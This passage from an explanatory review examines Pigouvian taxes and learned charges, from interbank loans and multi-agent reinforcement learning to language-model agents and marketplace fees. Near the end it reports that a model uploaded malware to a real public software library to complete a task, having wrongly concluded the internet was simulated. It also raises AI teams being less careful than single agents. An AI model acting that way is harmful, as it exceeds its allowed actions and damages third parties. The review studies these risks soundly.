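The formula requires a default probability for every bank. In the simulation, Poledna and Thurner calculated it from each bank's borrowing relative to its equity. Poledna, Molina-Borboa and colleagues had no such probabilities for Mexican banks in *The multi-layer network nature of systemic risk* (2015), so they used the Mexican government's for all of them. An error in A's probability would change both taxes in the small example by the same factor. The loan from B would still be taxed seven times as much as the other loan, but a tax that was too low might not outweigh a difference in interest rates.

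The regulator also needs data on every important link between banks. Mexico's central bank collects these data daily, and the Mexican study covered deposits and loans, derivatives, foreign exchange and securities. Measuring only one of these markets missed up to 90 per cent of the systemic risk. Even the sum of the four separate risks was too low, because losses in one market can weaken a bank in another. Deposits and loans contributed less risk than foreign exchange or securities. If a regulator taxed only loans, banks could move their dealings to riskier, untaxed markets.

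Banks with no direct link can also harm one another by selling assets they both own, as the funds did in August 2007. *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system* (2018) found that counting only direct links in Mexico missed up to half of the total risk. Caccioli describes an Austrian study in which loans alone or shared assets alone might cause little contagion, but both together could destabilise the system.

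The third assumption is that banks default independently. Adding up pᵢ × Rᵢ is a shortcut for considering every combination of defaults, which would be impractical for a large network. In a test with 15 banks, the shortcut was at most 3.5 per cent off. But the full calculation also assumes independence, so the test does not measure how much that assumption matters.

Suppose a bank with equity of 15 lends 10 to each of two other banks, which each have a 1 per cent chance of default. The lender can survive one default but not both. The probability that both default is 0.01 per cent if the defaults are independent, and 1 per cent if the two borrowers always default together. The formula gives an expected systemic loss of 0.27 in both cases. Calculating the joint default properly would lower the figure for the second case to 0.20, since the lender cannot lose more than its equity. Expected loss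 can therefore fall even as a collapse becomes much more likely, which is a reason to look at expected shortfall as well.

Zlatić, Gabbi and Abraham (2014), in *Reduction of systemic risk by means of Pigouvian taxation*, object to taxing individual transactions. If two banks make loans that soon cancel out, they may pay tax on the first even though the two loans together have no lasting effect. Zlatić and colleagues also doubt that regulators could identify risky transactions in real time, and fear that trying to do so would freeze the market. Poledna and Thurner reply that a central bank could hold each quote for a limited time, as an airline holds a reservation, and that the computation is easy even for several thousand banks.

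Zlatić and colleagues instead propose a rescue fund that banks pay into in proportion to their size. When a bank defaults, the fund pays that bank's lenders to stop the losses from spreading. In simulations using data from a European money market, a small levy greatly reduced the risk of cascades. The levy requires much less information than the tax, but it gives banks no reason to choose safer lenders.

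### Capital surcharges

After the 2008 crisis, regulators chose another approach. The international banking rules known as Basel III require the most systemically important banks to hold extra equity, between 1 and 3.5 per cent of their assets after weighting for risk. Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner (2016), in *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk*, tested these surcharges in an extended version of the same simulated economy. ("G-SIBs" are global systemically important banks.)

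The surcharges barely reduced losses, and cascades still reached up to 20 banks. The systemic risk tax removed almost all of the large losses, with a similar volume of lending. Doubling or tripling the surcharges reduced average losses, but lending fell by about the same factor. The higher surcharges also made more firms fail at the same time. A bank that has lost money must cut its lending to meet the higher requirement, which leaves firms short of cash and causes further losses.

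Part of the problem was how Basel III identifies important banks. Its score gives a lot of weight to what a bank owns, including what others owe it, which the bank could lose if they failed. How much others could lose if the bank itself failed depends on its debts. When Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner based the surcharge only on debts to other banks, the largest losses became less common but did not disappear. Basing it only on loans to other banks made medium-sized losses more likely and did not eliminate the large ones.

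The model left out two of the five categories in the Basel score, complexity and cross-border activity, because its banks had neither. Thurner helped design the tax, prove its theoretical advantages and compare it with the surcharges, so a test by other researchers in a different model would be valuable.

### A learned central controller

The tax changes which loans banks make. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, instead take the loans as given and train a central controller to inject money into banks before they fail. At each step, the controller sets a budget and divides it among the solvent banks. The price of a risky asset then changes, and some banks may default. The controller's reward is

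reward = change in banks' net worth − losses of outside creditors − 4/3 × budget − λ × number of new defaults

They trained each version of the controller ten times, starting from different random numbers, and compared it with three simple rules. The table gives results for networks of 200 banks with λ = 0.5. For the trained controllers, it shows the median of the ten runs, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

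| Method | Total reward | Money injected | Banks insolvent at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −97 | 0 | 185 |
| Give every solvent bank the same amount | −102 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Give everything to the bank with the largest shortfall | −286 | 472 | 145 |
| Controller, basic training | −61 (−83 to −42) | 750 | 16 |
| Controller, stabilised training | −43 (−72 to −40) | 392 | 17 |

The typical trained controller beat all three simple rules, but results varied widely between runs. In several versions, some runs did worse than all three rules. Those controllers set aside a budget, which had a cost, but gave none of it to any bank. More training did not fix this.

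The effect of the penalty also depended on the training method. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the median number of insolvent banks from 47 to 17 with stabilised training, but increased it from 10 to 16 with basic training. A designer who tested only the basic method might have concluded that penalising defaults does not help.

Detering and colleagues required the controller to treat banks in identical positions identically. In one small network, giving the whole budget to either of two identical banks would have prevented a collapse, but splitting it equally saved neither. The best equal treatment scored −12.5, compared with −1.5 for helping one bank. Treating everyone alike can rule out a solution that involves only one of them, as it did with the hundred agents that noticed a faulty price feed.

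Detering and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept. The banks in their model make no new loans, so the results cannot show whether real banks would take more risks if they expected a rescue.

### Applying the tax to AI agents

All of this evidence comes from real or simulated banks. A similar tax would be easiest to apply to AI agents that deal with one another through a single platform, because the platform's operator could record every transaction and quote a charge in advance.

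The data would be harder to get in other settings. Central banks can require banks to report their loans, but the disclosure Aldridge and Krawciw want from firms is only a proposal. A loan's fixed amount also limits what the lender can lose, whereas the loss from a stolen password or a misleading message has no such limit, so it is unclear what number should replace Lᵢⱼ.

The assumption that failures are independent is probably the least realistic one for AI agents, since many of them share a foundation model. Poledna and Thurner suggest adding a term for groups of banks that may default together. A designer could add such a term for all the agents that share a model, but would first have to estimate the probability that they fail together.

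## Training agents on the charge

A charge gives an agent a reason to avoid harm, but the agent has to learn by trial and error that harmful actions incur the charge. Whether it learns this depends largely on when it is charged and on what the other agents are learning at the same time.

### How a charge enters learning

During training, an agent plays through many runs of its task. After each run, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than usual, and less likely if they were lower. Many algorithms calculate this difference for every action:

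advantage = (rewards − charges from this step to the end of the run) − (usual total from this situation)

The charge affects what the agent learns only by changing the advantage of each action. If the charge arrives immediately, it lowers the advantage of the harmful action and of whatever the agent did earlier. If it arrives 100 steps later, it also lowers the advantage of the 100 actions in between, none of which caused the harm. These errors average out, but that may take a very large number of runs.

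*RUDDER* (2018) describes how learning gets harder as the delay between action and reward grows. Algorithms that learn from the total reward of each run get very noisy estimates. Others update their estimate for each step from their estimate for the next, and the number of updates they need grows exponentially with the number of steps between action and reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) still calls late rewards a long-standing obstacle.

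Agents have difficulty learning from rare charges, even when the charges arrive immediately. Suppose an action earns an agent 1 and has a 1 in 500 chance of costing others 1,000. The expected harm is 2, so the agent should not take the action. But if it tries the action 100 times, there is an 82 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong, and in that case training makes the action more likely. The average net reward is −1, but results vary so much that estimating it with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 8,000 tries.

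### Charging for predicted harm

A designer who can estimate the risk could instead charge the agent 2 every time it takes the action. The average charge is the same, but every try now has a net reward of −1, so the agent learns quickly. The charge also applies when the agent takes the risk and no harm results.

Charging an agent for predicted losses only works if the prediction is good. If the designer sets the risk too low, at 1 in 2,000, the charge is 0.50 and the agent keeps taking the action however many losses follow. Charges for actual losses would eventually teach the agent to avoid the action. A designer can use actual losses to correct the predictions, but estimating the risk of a rare collapse may take a million simulated runs.

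*RUDDER* makes a related correction for delay. A neural network learns to predict the total reward of a run from the whole sequence of situations and actions, and the algorithm moves reward to the steps that changed the prediction. If a large sale makes a crash more likely, the algorithm moves part of the penalty for the crash back to the sale. The network learns from examples, so the method helps less with harms that almost never occur in training.

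Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, learn an early signal by ranking whole runs. Two agents pick apples from a shared tree on an 8-by-8 grid, and the researchers disrupt the system. They score each run by how well the group withstands the disruption and recovers, using four indicators: how much each agent eats, how many apples remain, how equal the agents' shares are, and how long agents go without food. They then fit a reward function R so that runs with better scores have higher totals. In one version, the probability that run 1 ranks above run 2 is

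P = e^(total R in run 1) / ( e^(total R in run 1) + e^(total R in run 2) )

Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own used up the apples less often. The learned reward depends on the situation, not on who caused it, so it signals a coming collapse without attributing it to either agent. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) similarly trains a reward predictor on comparisons between collective outcomes and uses it to give frequent signals to separate agents.

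### The prisoner's dilemma

Even a prompt and accurate charge can fail if it is based on the wrong quantity. The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, is simple enough to work through by hand. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so skilled learners end up with 1 each instead of 3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses the same kind of gap in road traffic, between what independent learners achieve and what a central planner could. As with collusion, closing the gap requires changing the agents' rewards, such as by adding a toll, rather than improving their learning.

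When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 3 compared with mutual cooperation, so total welfare falls from 6 to 5. The table compares two possible charges.

| Charge for defecting | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | Defect |
| The fall in total welfare (1) | 3 | 4 | Defect |
| The other player's loss (3) | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |

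A charge equal to the fall in total welfare fails because it counts the defector's gain twice. The gain of 2 is already in the defector's reward, and it also reduces the charge from 3 to 1. Such a charge deters an action only if the harm to others is more than twice the agent's gain.

Charging a player for the other player's loss is Pigou's rule, with λ = 1. The charge also favours cooperation when the other player defects. Defecting then reduces the other player's reward by 4, so the player's net reward is 1 − 4 = −3, compared with 0 for cooperating.

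### Inequity aversion

Before anyone trained a tax planner for these problems, researchers tried giving agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human behaviour from economics:

new reward = own reward − α × (average amount others are ahead) − β × (average amount the agent is ahead)

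Both averages cover all the other agents, and the comparison uses each agent's recent rewards. A high α resembles envy, and a high β resembles guilt.

The experiments used groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing if waste fills a nearby river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games.

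Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned the river. Envy worked better in Harvest, where agents can fine one another. Each fine takes 1 from the reward of the agent that issues it and 50 from the reward of the agent that receives it. A single envious agent was enough to keep the others from overharvesting, but the fines wasted a large part of the group's reward.

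Both signals work because they arrive early. An agent that picks apples while others clean receives the guilt penalty as soon as its reward exceeds theirs, long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signals, their benefit disappeared, which is direct evidence that a charge of the right size can fail if it arrives late.

Inequality is a poor measure of harm. Two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma get equal rewards, so a charge on inequality penalises neither, although each lowers the other's reward by 4. The same charge does penalise an agent that finds extra apples without hurting anyone. Agents penalised for getting ahead are also easy to exploit, because they hold back while selfish agents take the apples.

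### Agents that pay one another

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO, a method in which agents learn to reward others for useful actions. After each run, the agents that received these rewards update their behaviour, and all the agents play again. Each giver then adjusts what it gives according to the change in its own reward, minus the amount it gave away. The rewards agents give can't be negative, so LIO agents can reward help but can't charge for harm.

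Yang and colleagues introduced a game called Escape Room to test this. An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for moving anywhere while the door is shut. With two agents, one has to pull the lever, and the best total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents, two have to pull it, and the best total is 8.

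Ordinary agents never solved the game, because no agent gained by pulling the lever. LIO agents came close to the highest possible total reward in both versions, over 20 training runs. Yang and colleagues also gave ordinary agents an extra action for rewarding other agents. These agents sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely. A reward changes the other agent's behaviour only in later games, so ordinary training does not connect giving the reward with its benefit.

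LIO agents still act in their own interest. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to reward its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. The pair's total reward was close to −3, worse than the −2 from mutual cooperation (all the rewards in that version are zero or negative).

### LOPT, a learned tax planner

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LOPT*, hand the job to a central planner. LOPT, short for Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax, trains the planner alongside the agents:

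1. The agents act, and each receives its ordinary reward from the game.
2. The planner observes the state of the whole game, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent tax.
3. It sets a tax rate and an allowance rate for each agent, and decides how much of the bank's balance to release.
4. The agents update their behaviour using their rewards after tax and allowances.
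5. The planner updates its own behaviour to increase the total of the agents' ordinary rewards. A further term discourages it from collecting much more than it pays out, or the reverse.

Leaving out the bank, agent i's new reward is

new rᵢ = rᵢ − θᵢ × rᵢ + δᵢ × Σ ( θⱼ × rⱼ )

where θᵢ is its tax rate and δᵢ its share of the tax collected from everyone. In the two-agent Escape Room, suppose the planner taxes the agent at the door at 30 per cent and gives the proceeds to the one at the lever. Their rewards change from 10 and −1 to 7 and 2. The total is still 9, but pulling the lever now pays better than standing still.

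The tax is a share of the agent's reward, so an agent that does harm at a step where it receives no reward is not taxed at that step. The planner can tax it when it next receives a reward, but the charge is then delayed.

### The sign error in LOPT's equations

Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality, in equation 6 of their paper, as

E = (total welfare if everyone acts optimally) − (total welfare if this agent alone does something else)

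E can never be negative. In our prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector has an E of 6 − 5 = 1. Equation 7 sets the adjustment to the agent's reward equal to E, and equation 8 adds it to the reward. The defector would therefore get 5 + 1 = 6, a bonus for defecting. A shorter version, *Learning Optimal "Pigovian Tax" in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), has the same plus sign.

The plus sign in the 2025 paper is probably a mistake for a minus sign. The appendix sets the tax rate of an agent that does harm at E divided by the agent's reward, and the tax formula subtracts the result. The main text also reports that the adjustment makes cooperation the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma. A plus sign would make that impossible, because a bonus can only make defecting against a cooperator more attractive.

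Correcting it does not fully solve the problem, because E is the fall in total welfare rather than the loss to others. In our game, the paper's definition gives a charge of 1, so the defector would get 5 − 1 = 4, still more than the 3 for cooperating. The appendix's proof that the planner learns the right tax requires defecting to yield less than cooperating once the tax is included, which here means a charge above 2.

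The experiments do not depend on these equations, because the planner never calculates E. It tries different rates and keeps those that raise total welfare. The rates it learns therefore do not measure harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, a charge of 2.10 for defecting leads to the same cooperation as a charge of 3 or 50, so the planner's search does not favour the correct one. Hua and colleagues accordingly prove only that the learned tax is "qualitatively" equivalent to the optimal one, and their proof leaves out the agents' influence on one another. The learned rates may be good enough for training, but they would be a poor basis for billing operators.

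### How LOPT performed

| Game | Agents | Main methods compared | LOPT's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | 2 or 3 | Ordinary learning, LIO | Reached the best possible total |
| Cleanup, 7-by-7 and 10-by-10 maps | 2 | Ordinary learning, inequity aversion, LIO, two others | Close to the best possible total |
| Cleanup, 18-by-25 map | 5 | Ordinary learning, two others | Higher total than any of them |

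(The "two others" are a method in which agents model one another's behaviour and one that rewards social curiosity.)

In Escape Room, LOPT agents learned to finish in a single step. LIO agents also came close to the best total but sometimes went back to defecting. In Cleanup, LIO did badly once agents could turn around, which Yang and colleagues' version of the game had not allowed. Hua and colleagues found LIO's results unstable even without turning, although Yang and colleagues had found them close to the best possible total.

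In one run of the five-agent game, the taxes led the agents to divide the work, which nobody had programmed them to do. Two agents picked apples full time and paid heavy taxes. Another cleaned the river full time, and its income came from allowances. The remaining two did both, paying tax when they picked apples and receiving allowances when they cleaned.

The comparison favours LOPT in one respect, because only LOPT has a planner that sees everything and works to increase the group's total reward. Including agents trained directly on that total would have helped show how much the taxes add. Yang and colleagues included a centrally trained group of this kind in their Cleanup experiments, as an approximate upper limit on performance. Hughes and colleagues warn that shared rewards become harder to learn from as groups grow. Taxes might therefore have a larger advantage in large groups, but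 LOPT was tested with at most five agents.

### When everyone is learning

When a planner and the agents learn at the same time, the right charge keeps changing. It depends on how the agents act, and each change to the charge changes which actions are best for them.

A common solution is to adjust the charge slowly. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, use the rule

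new charge = (1 − η) × old charge + η × current marginal harm to others

In a simple example, an agent gains 10q − q²/2 from an amount q of some activity and does harm of q²/2. Its marginal harm is q, and if it faces a charge per unit, it chooses q = 10 − charge. Gain minus harm is greatest at q = 5, which the agent chooses when the charge is 5. Each update moves the charge a fraction η of the way to the current marginal harm. With η = 1 and a starting charge of 0, the agent chooses 10, the charge jumps to 10, the agent stops, the charge falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With η = 0.1, the charge rises to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and gradually settles at 5.

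Maheshwari and colleagues prove that whenever their rule settles, the outcome is the best one for society, and they give conditions under which it settles. The planner doesn't need to know how the agents learn, but it must know how a small change in each agent's action would change costs. The proof also assumes that the cost to society rises smoothly and at an increasing rate.

A market that collapses at the sixtieth sale does not meet that assumption. With 50 agents selling, one more sale does no harm, so the rule would lower the charge towards zero and more agents would sell. After the collapse, one more sale adds no further harm, so the charge would stay near zero. The planner would have to predict the threshold or cap the number of sales.

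*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) describes a planner that does not need to know the agents' preferences in advance. The planner makes small random changes to the incentives, infers the preferences from how the agents respond, and reduces the changes over time. The agents' behaviour provably converges to the social optimum, but the proof covers only systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

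Varying the charge also helps the agents learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the AI Economist, an earlier system that inspired part of LOPT's design. Its planner sets income taxes for simulated workers. Training keeps the tax rates varied at first so that the workers learn to respond to a wide range of them. In a game with four workers, the learned taxes reportedly raised total welfare 8 per cent above the level reached with a standard formula from economics.

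Once agents behave well, they stop producing examples of bad behaviour, which can make the incentives less accurate. In one of Yang and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, an LIO agent learned to give larger rewards for successful cleaning than for failed attempts. By 40,000 runs, its partner was cleaning reliably, and the LIO agent had begun to reward failed attempts too, probably because it no longer encountered any. Yang and colleagues suggest making agents keep trying other actions. That does little harm in a game, but in a real market it would mean causing some harm on purpose.

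### Learning the smallest payment that works

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a principal, such as an insurer or a regulator, that suffers from an agent's actions and can pay the agent to act differently. Suppose a polluting action is worth 10 to the agent and a clean one is worth 6, so the smallest payment that makes the agent switch is 4. The principal doesn't know this figure, so it searches for it by making offers. The agent accepts 5, refuses 2.50 and then 3.75, and accepts 4.375, and the offers continue to close in on 4.

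Once the principal knows the smallest payment that induces each action in each situation, it learns which actions are worth paying for. If the pollution costs it 7, it pays about 4 for the clean action, and total welfare rises from 3 to 6. If the pollution costs it 3, it pays nothing, which is also best for total welfare. Helou proves that the average welfare loss from imperfect decisions shrinks towards zero over time.

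The proof makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that the agent learns to respond almost perfectly to whatever payments it is offered, which rules out refusing a fair offer to get a better one later. The second is that every situation comes up often while the principal is searching. For systemic risk, those situations would include ones in which the system has collapsed, so the search would have to take place in a simulation.

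Helou's simulation is much simpler than the theory. A single agent travels along a line and can choose a fast, polluting move, a slower one, or a detour that removes pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised total welfare. The simulation did not test the search for the smallest payment, and with only one agent it could not test joint harm.

### From small games to real systems

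These experiments show that charges and payments can lead selfish learners to cooperate, and that timing matters. They also help rule out methods, since one that fails with two agents on a 10-by-10 map is unlikely to work in a market. Success is harder to interpret because the games leave out much of what makes systemic risk difficult.

In Escape Room and Cleanup, everyone who can be harmed is a player, so the planner can calculate total welfare by adding up the players' rewards. In a real system, the designer would also need a model of outsiders' losses, much as RECON requires a model of side effects.

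The harm in these games also occurs often. Cleanup starts with so much waste that no apples grow, so agents experience the effect of neglecting the river in every run. Agents in a real market might never experience a collapse during training. Harvest is closer to a market collapse because its patches can die permanently, but Hua and colleagues did not test LOPT on it.

The planner takes the whole map and every agent's actions and rewards as input, so it, like the tax on interbank loans, would be easiest to use on a single platform. Hua and colleagues hope to develop a decentralised version that needs less computation. They had not released their code when the paper appeared, which makes their results harder to check.

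Agents may also behave differently with partners they did not train with. The LOPT experiments tested agents only with the partners they had trained with. *SocialJax*, a collection of social dilemmas for testing learning agents, notes that an earlier collection, Melting Pot, measures how well agents cope with new partners.

LOPT's agents choose actions based on their own observations, so they could in principle work without the planner after training. But if they kept learning from their original rewards, they would once more benefit from leaving the cleaning to others. A designer would have to either stop their learning or keep charging them.

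## Language-model agents: training signals and transaction fees

The agents in LOPT and similar experiments learned from a numerical reward at every step of a game. Developers train language-model agents mainly on ratings of their answers, written principles and checks of whether they completed a task. Most models stop learning once people start using them. A designer can therefore build a charge into the training signals or impose it from outside on the finished agent's actions.

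### Harm to third parties in written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, including towards people outside the conversation. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), if the business deploying Claude and a user want different things, Claude should generally side with the business unless this would cause significant harm to third parties. Claude should also avoid actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even when asked to take them.

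In less extreme cases, Claude has to weigh the possible harm against the benefits. Anthropic lists eight considerations that affect how much weight a harm should get, and most of them correspond closely to factors used to calculate a charge.

| Consideration | Closest counterpart in a charge |
|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Expected loss |
| Counterfactual impact | Leave-one-out contribution |
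| Severity, including whether anyone can reverse the harm | Size of the loss |
| Breadth | Number of people whose losses count |
| Whether Claude is the immediate cause | Attribution |
| Consent | Which losses count at all |
| Claude's responsibility, for example if someone deceived it | Blame, given what the agent knew |
| Vulnerability of the people affected | Size of the loss to those people |

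Anthropic attaches no numbers to these considerations, so nothing in the document corresponds to the penalty weight λ. The document also gives less weight to indirect harm than a Pigouvian tax would. In one of its examples, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, whereas a Pigouvian tax would depend only on how much harm each locksmith added.

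Counterfactual impact, like a leave-one-out charge, can be zero for each of many copies of a model that do harm together. Anthropic partly corrects for this by asking Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to find the best response to all of them. Some requests may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

The same exercise could help with systemic risk. In the earlier market example, 100 agents each gain 10 by selling, and the sixtieth sale costs everyone else 3,000. If all the agents are copies of one model, the policy "sell" produces a total of −2,000 and "don't sell" produces zero. If each copy instead sold with a probability of 40 per cent, the total gain would average about 400 and sales would almost never reach 60. But each copy would need a rough estimate of how many others there were, and imagining other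 users does not help with agents built on a different company's model.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. "Foreseeable consequences" can include indirect harm, but would exclude a joint harm that no single agent could foresee.

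Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes that it was previously a root-level principle, which neither users nor developers can override. Users may now have more freedom to authorise side effects. That makes sense when an effect falls on the user's own files, but less so when it falls on a stranger who has not authorised it. The Spec's other limits on harm still apply in that case.

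### From a document to a reward

Anthropic uses its constitution in training both to create synthetic examples and to rank responses, as Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports. Claude itself produces many kinds of these examples. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe the usual methods for training large models:

1. The model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
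2. People compare pairs of its answers, or another model compares them using written principles.
3. A reward model learns to predict which answer would win each comparison.
4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high predicted rewards more likely.

A principle about third parties affects the reward at the second step if it changes which answer wins. Reward models often use the formula that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues applied to whole runs, in which the gap between two rewards determines how often one answer beats the other. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one harms a third party. The gap between their rewards is then, in effect, the charge for the harm. It is 1 if the harmless answer wins 73 per cent of comparisons, 2 if it wins 88 per cent, and 4.6 if it wins 99 per cent.

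The gap measures how consistently the judges prefer the harmless answer, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the other answer does. Judges might agree 99 per cent of the time about both a harm of 10 and a harm of 10,000, and both harms would then get the same charge of 4.6. If the harmful method also earned a reward of 5 for completing a task that the harmless one could not, training would favour the harmful method in both cases. A developer can raise the weight on the ratings, but that raises the charge for both harms equally.

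Joint harm is harder to include because a judge usually sees one answer at a time. An answer recommending a popular share may look harmless on its own but cause harm if a million people receive it. Developers could pay to simulate many agents giving the same answer and show judges the results.

Training does not guarantee that a model will follow the principles. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The malware was gone within an hour. If the model estimated the harm as zero, even a very high penalty weight would have made no difference. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *Introducing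 Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) introduces OpenAI's tests for measuring this gap.

### Fees for data and messages

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose building some of the incentives into the marketplace where agents deal with one another. Agents would pay fees for actions that use a disproportionate amount of computation, pollute shared information or add to systemic risk. The fees would work as a Pigouvian tax on the price of an agent's services.

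Their most detailed example is a shared database that agents search by meaning rather than by exact words. If an agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries, other agents' searches become less accurate and more expensive. The database would therefore compare each new entry with verified ones and charge a fee for the predicted harm before accepting it. An entry that was 95 per cent redundant would incur a high fee, and new, verifiable information a low one.

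The right fee depends on more than an entry's similarity to existing ones. Suppose a redundant entry adds 0.001 units of harm to every later search. The total harm is 2 units if agents search the database 2,000 times before someone removes the entry, but only 0.02 if they search it 20 times. A near-identical entry can also be useful, as when a second independent report confirms the first. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and that using the fee more broadly would require ways to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

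They also suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on the Tobin tax on financial transactions. Sending a message costs an agent almost nothing, so it can flood others with offers or requests. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 offers because one might earn it 5. A tax of 0.001 per message would cost it 10 and make this unprofitable, while an agent that sent one useful request would pay only 0.001.

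Like the flat tax on interbank loans, a flat tax on messages does not distinguish harmful transactions from harmless ones. It would tax spam and a warning about a faulty price feed equally. Tomašev and colleagues say such taxes have risks and downsides. A marketplace could avoid one of these downsides by exempting warnings, provided it also had a way to discourage false alarms.

One proposal is to use automatic circuit breakers in sudden crises. These could raise transaction costs or limit the speed of particular agents when activity becomes unusually fast, and pause all non-essential activity if necessary. A fee that rises before the market reaches its breaking point could deter the 60th sale without charging the first 50, but it would have to rise early enough for the agents to respond.

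### Identity, logs and deposits

To collect a fee, the marketplace has to identify who owes it. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent, unforgeable cryptographic identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Otherwise, an owner could run up charges under one identity and start again under another.

The marketplace would also keep a log of transactions and decisions. Each entry would include a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone altered an old entry, the code in the next entry would no longer match. Investigators could trace a harmful outcome back through many interactions to the decision that started it. The log would provide much of the data needed for attribution, but investigators would still have to estimate the baseline.

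For high-stakes tasks, an agent would first have to deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. Suppose an agent gains 10 from a negligent action that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. A bond of 100 would not deter it, because it would expect to lose only 5. The bond would have to exceed 200. Even with a large bond, the agent would not be charged for harm it caused without negligence, such as by selling an asset when many other agents happen to be selling.

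### Careful agents can lose business

Safety checks take time and computation, so a careful agent may cost more than a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents could therefore lose business, a problem they call adverse selection. The term usually describes markets where buyers cannot judge quality, so low-quality goods drive out better ones that cost more to provide.

Suppose two agents do the same job equally well for their customers, but the careless one does expected harm of 5 to other people.

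| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price without a charge | 12 | 10 |
| Price if the owner pays for all the harm | 12 | 15 |
| Price if the owner pays for 30 per cent of the harm | 12 | 11.50 |

Without a charge, customers choose the careless agent and society loses 3. Charging the careless agent's owner for all the harm makes customers choose the careful agent instead. Charging for 30 per cent of the harm does not, because the careful agent becomes cheaper only when the charge covers more than 40 per cent. The marketplace can therefore rely on imperfect attribution, provided it attributes enough of the harm for the charge to exceed the difference in cost between the two agents.

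Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that allow careful agents to charge more. This could work well when customers themselves would suffer from a careless agent's mistakes and cannot tell careful agents from careless ones. When the harm falls on outsiders, customers have less reason to pay extra for a certified agent, just as some car buyers may pay little attention to the safety of pedestrians. A marketplace could give customers a reason by accepting only certified agents for high-stakes work, which Tomašev and colleagues also recommend. They acknowledge that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

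Developers who add a penalty during training may similarly lose customers to rivals if the penalty makes their agent slower or less willing to take profitable actions. A fee on every agent in a marketplace avoids this, as long as customers cannot easily move to a marketplace without one.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Even if training makes a single agent careful, a team of identical agents may be less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100.

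Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the goals. In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not contact one another.

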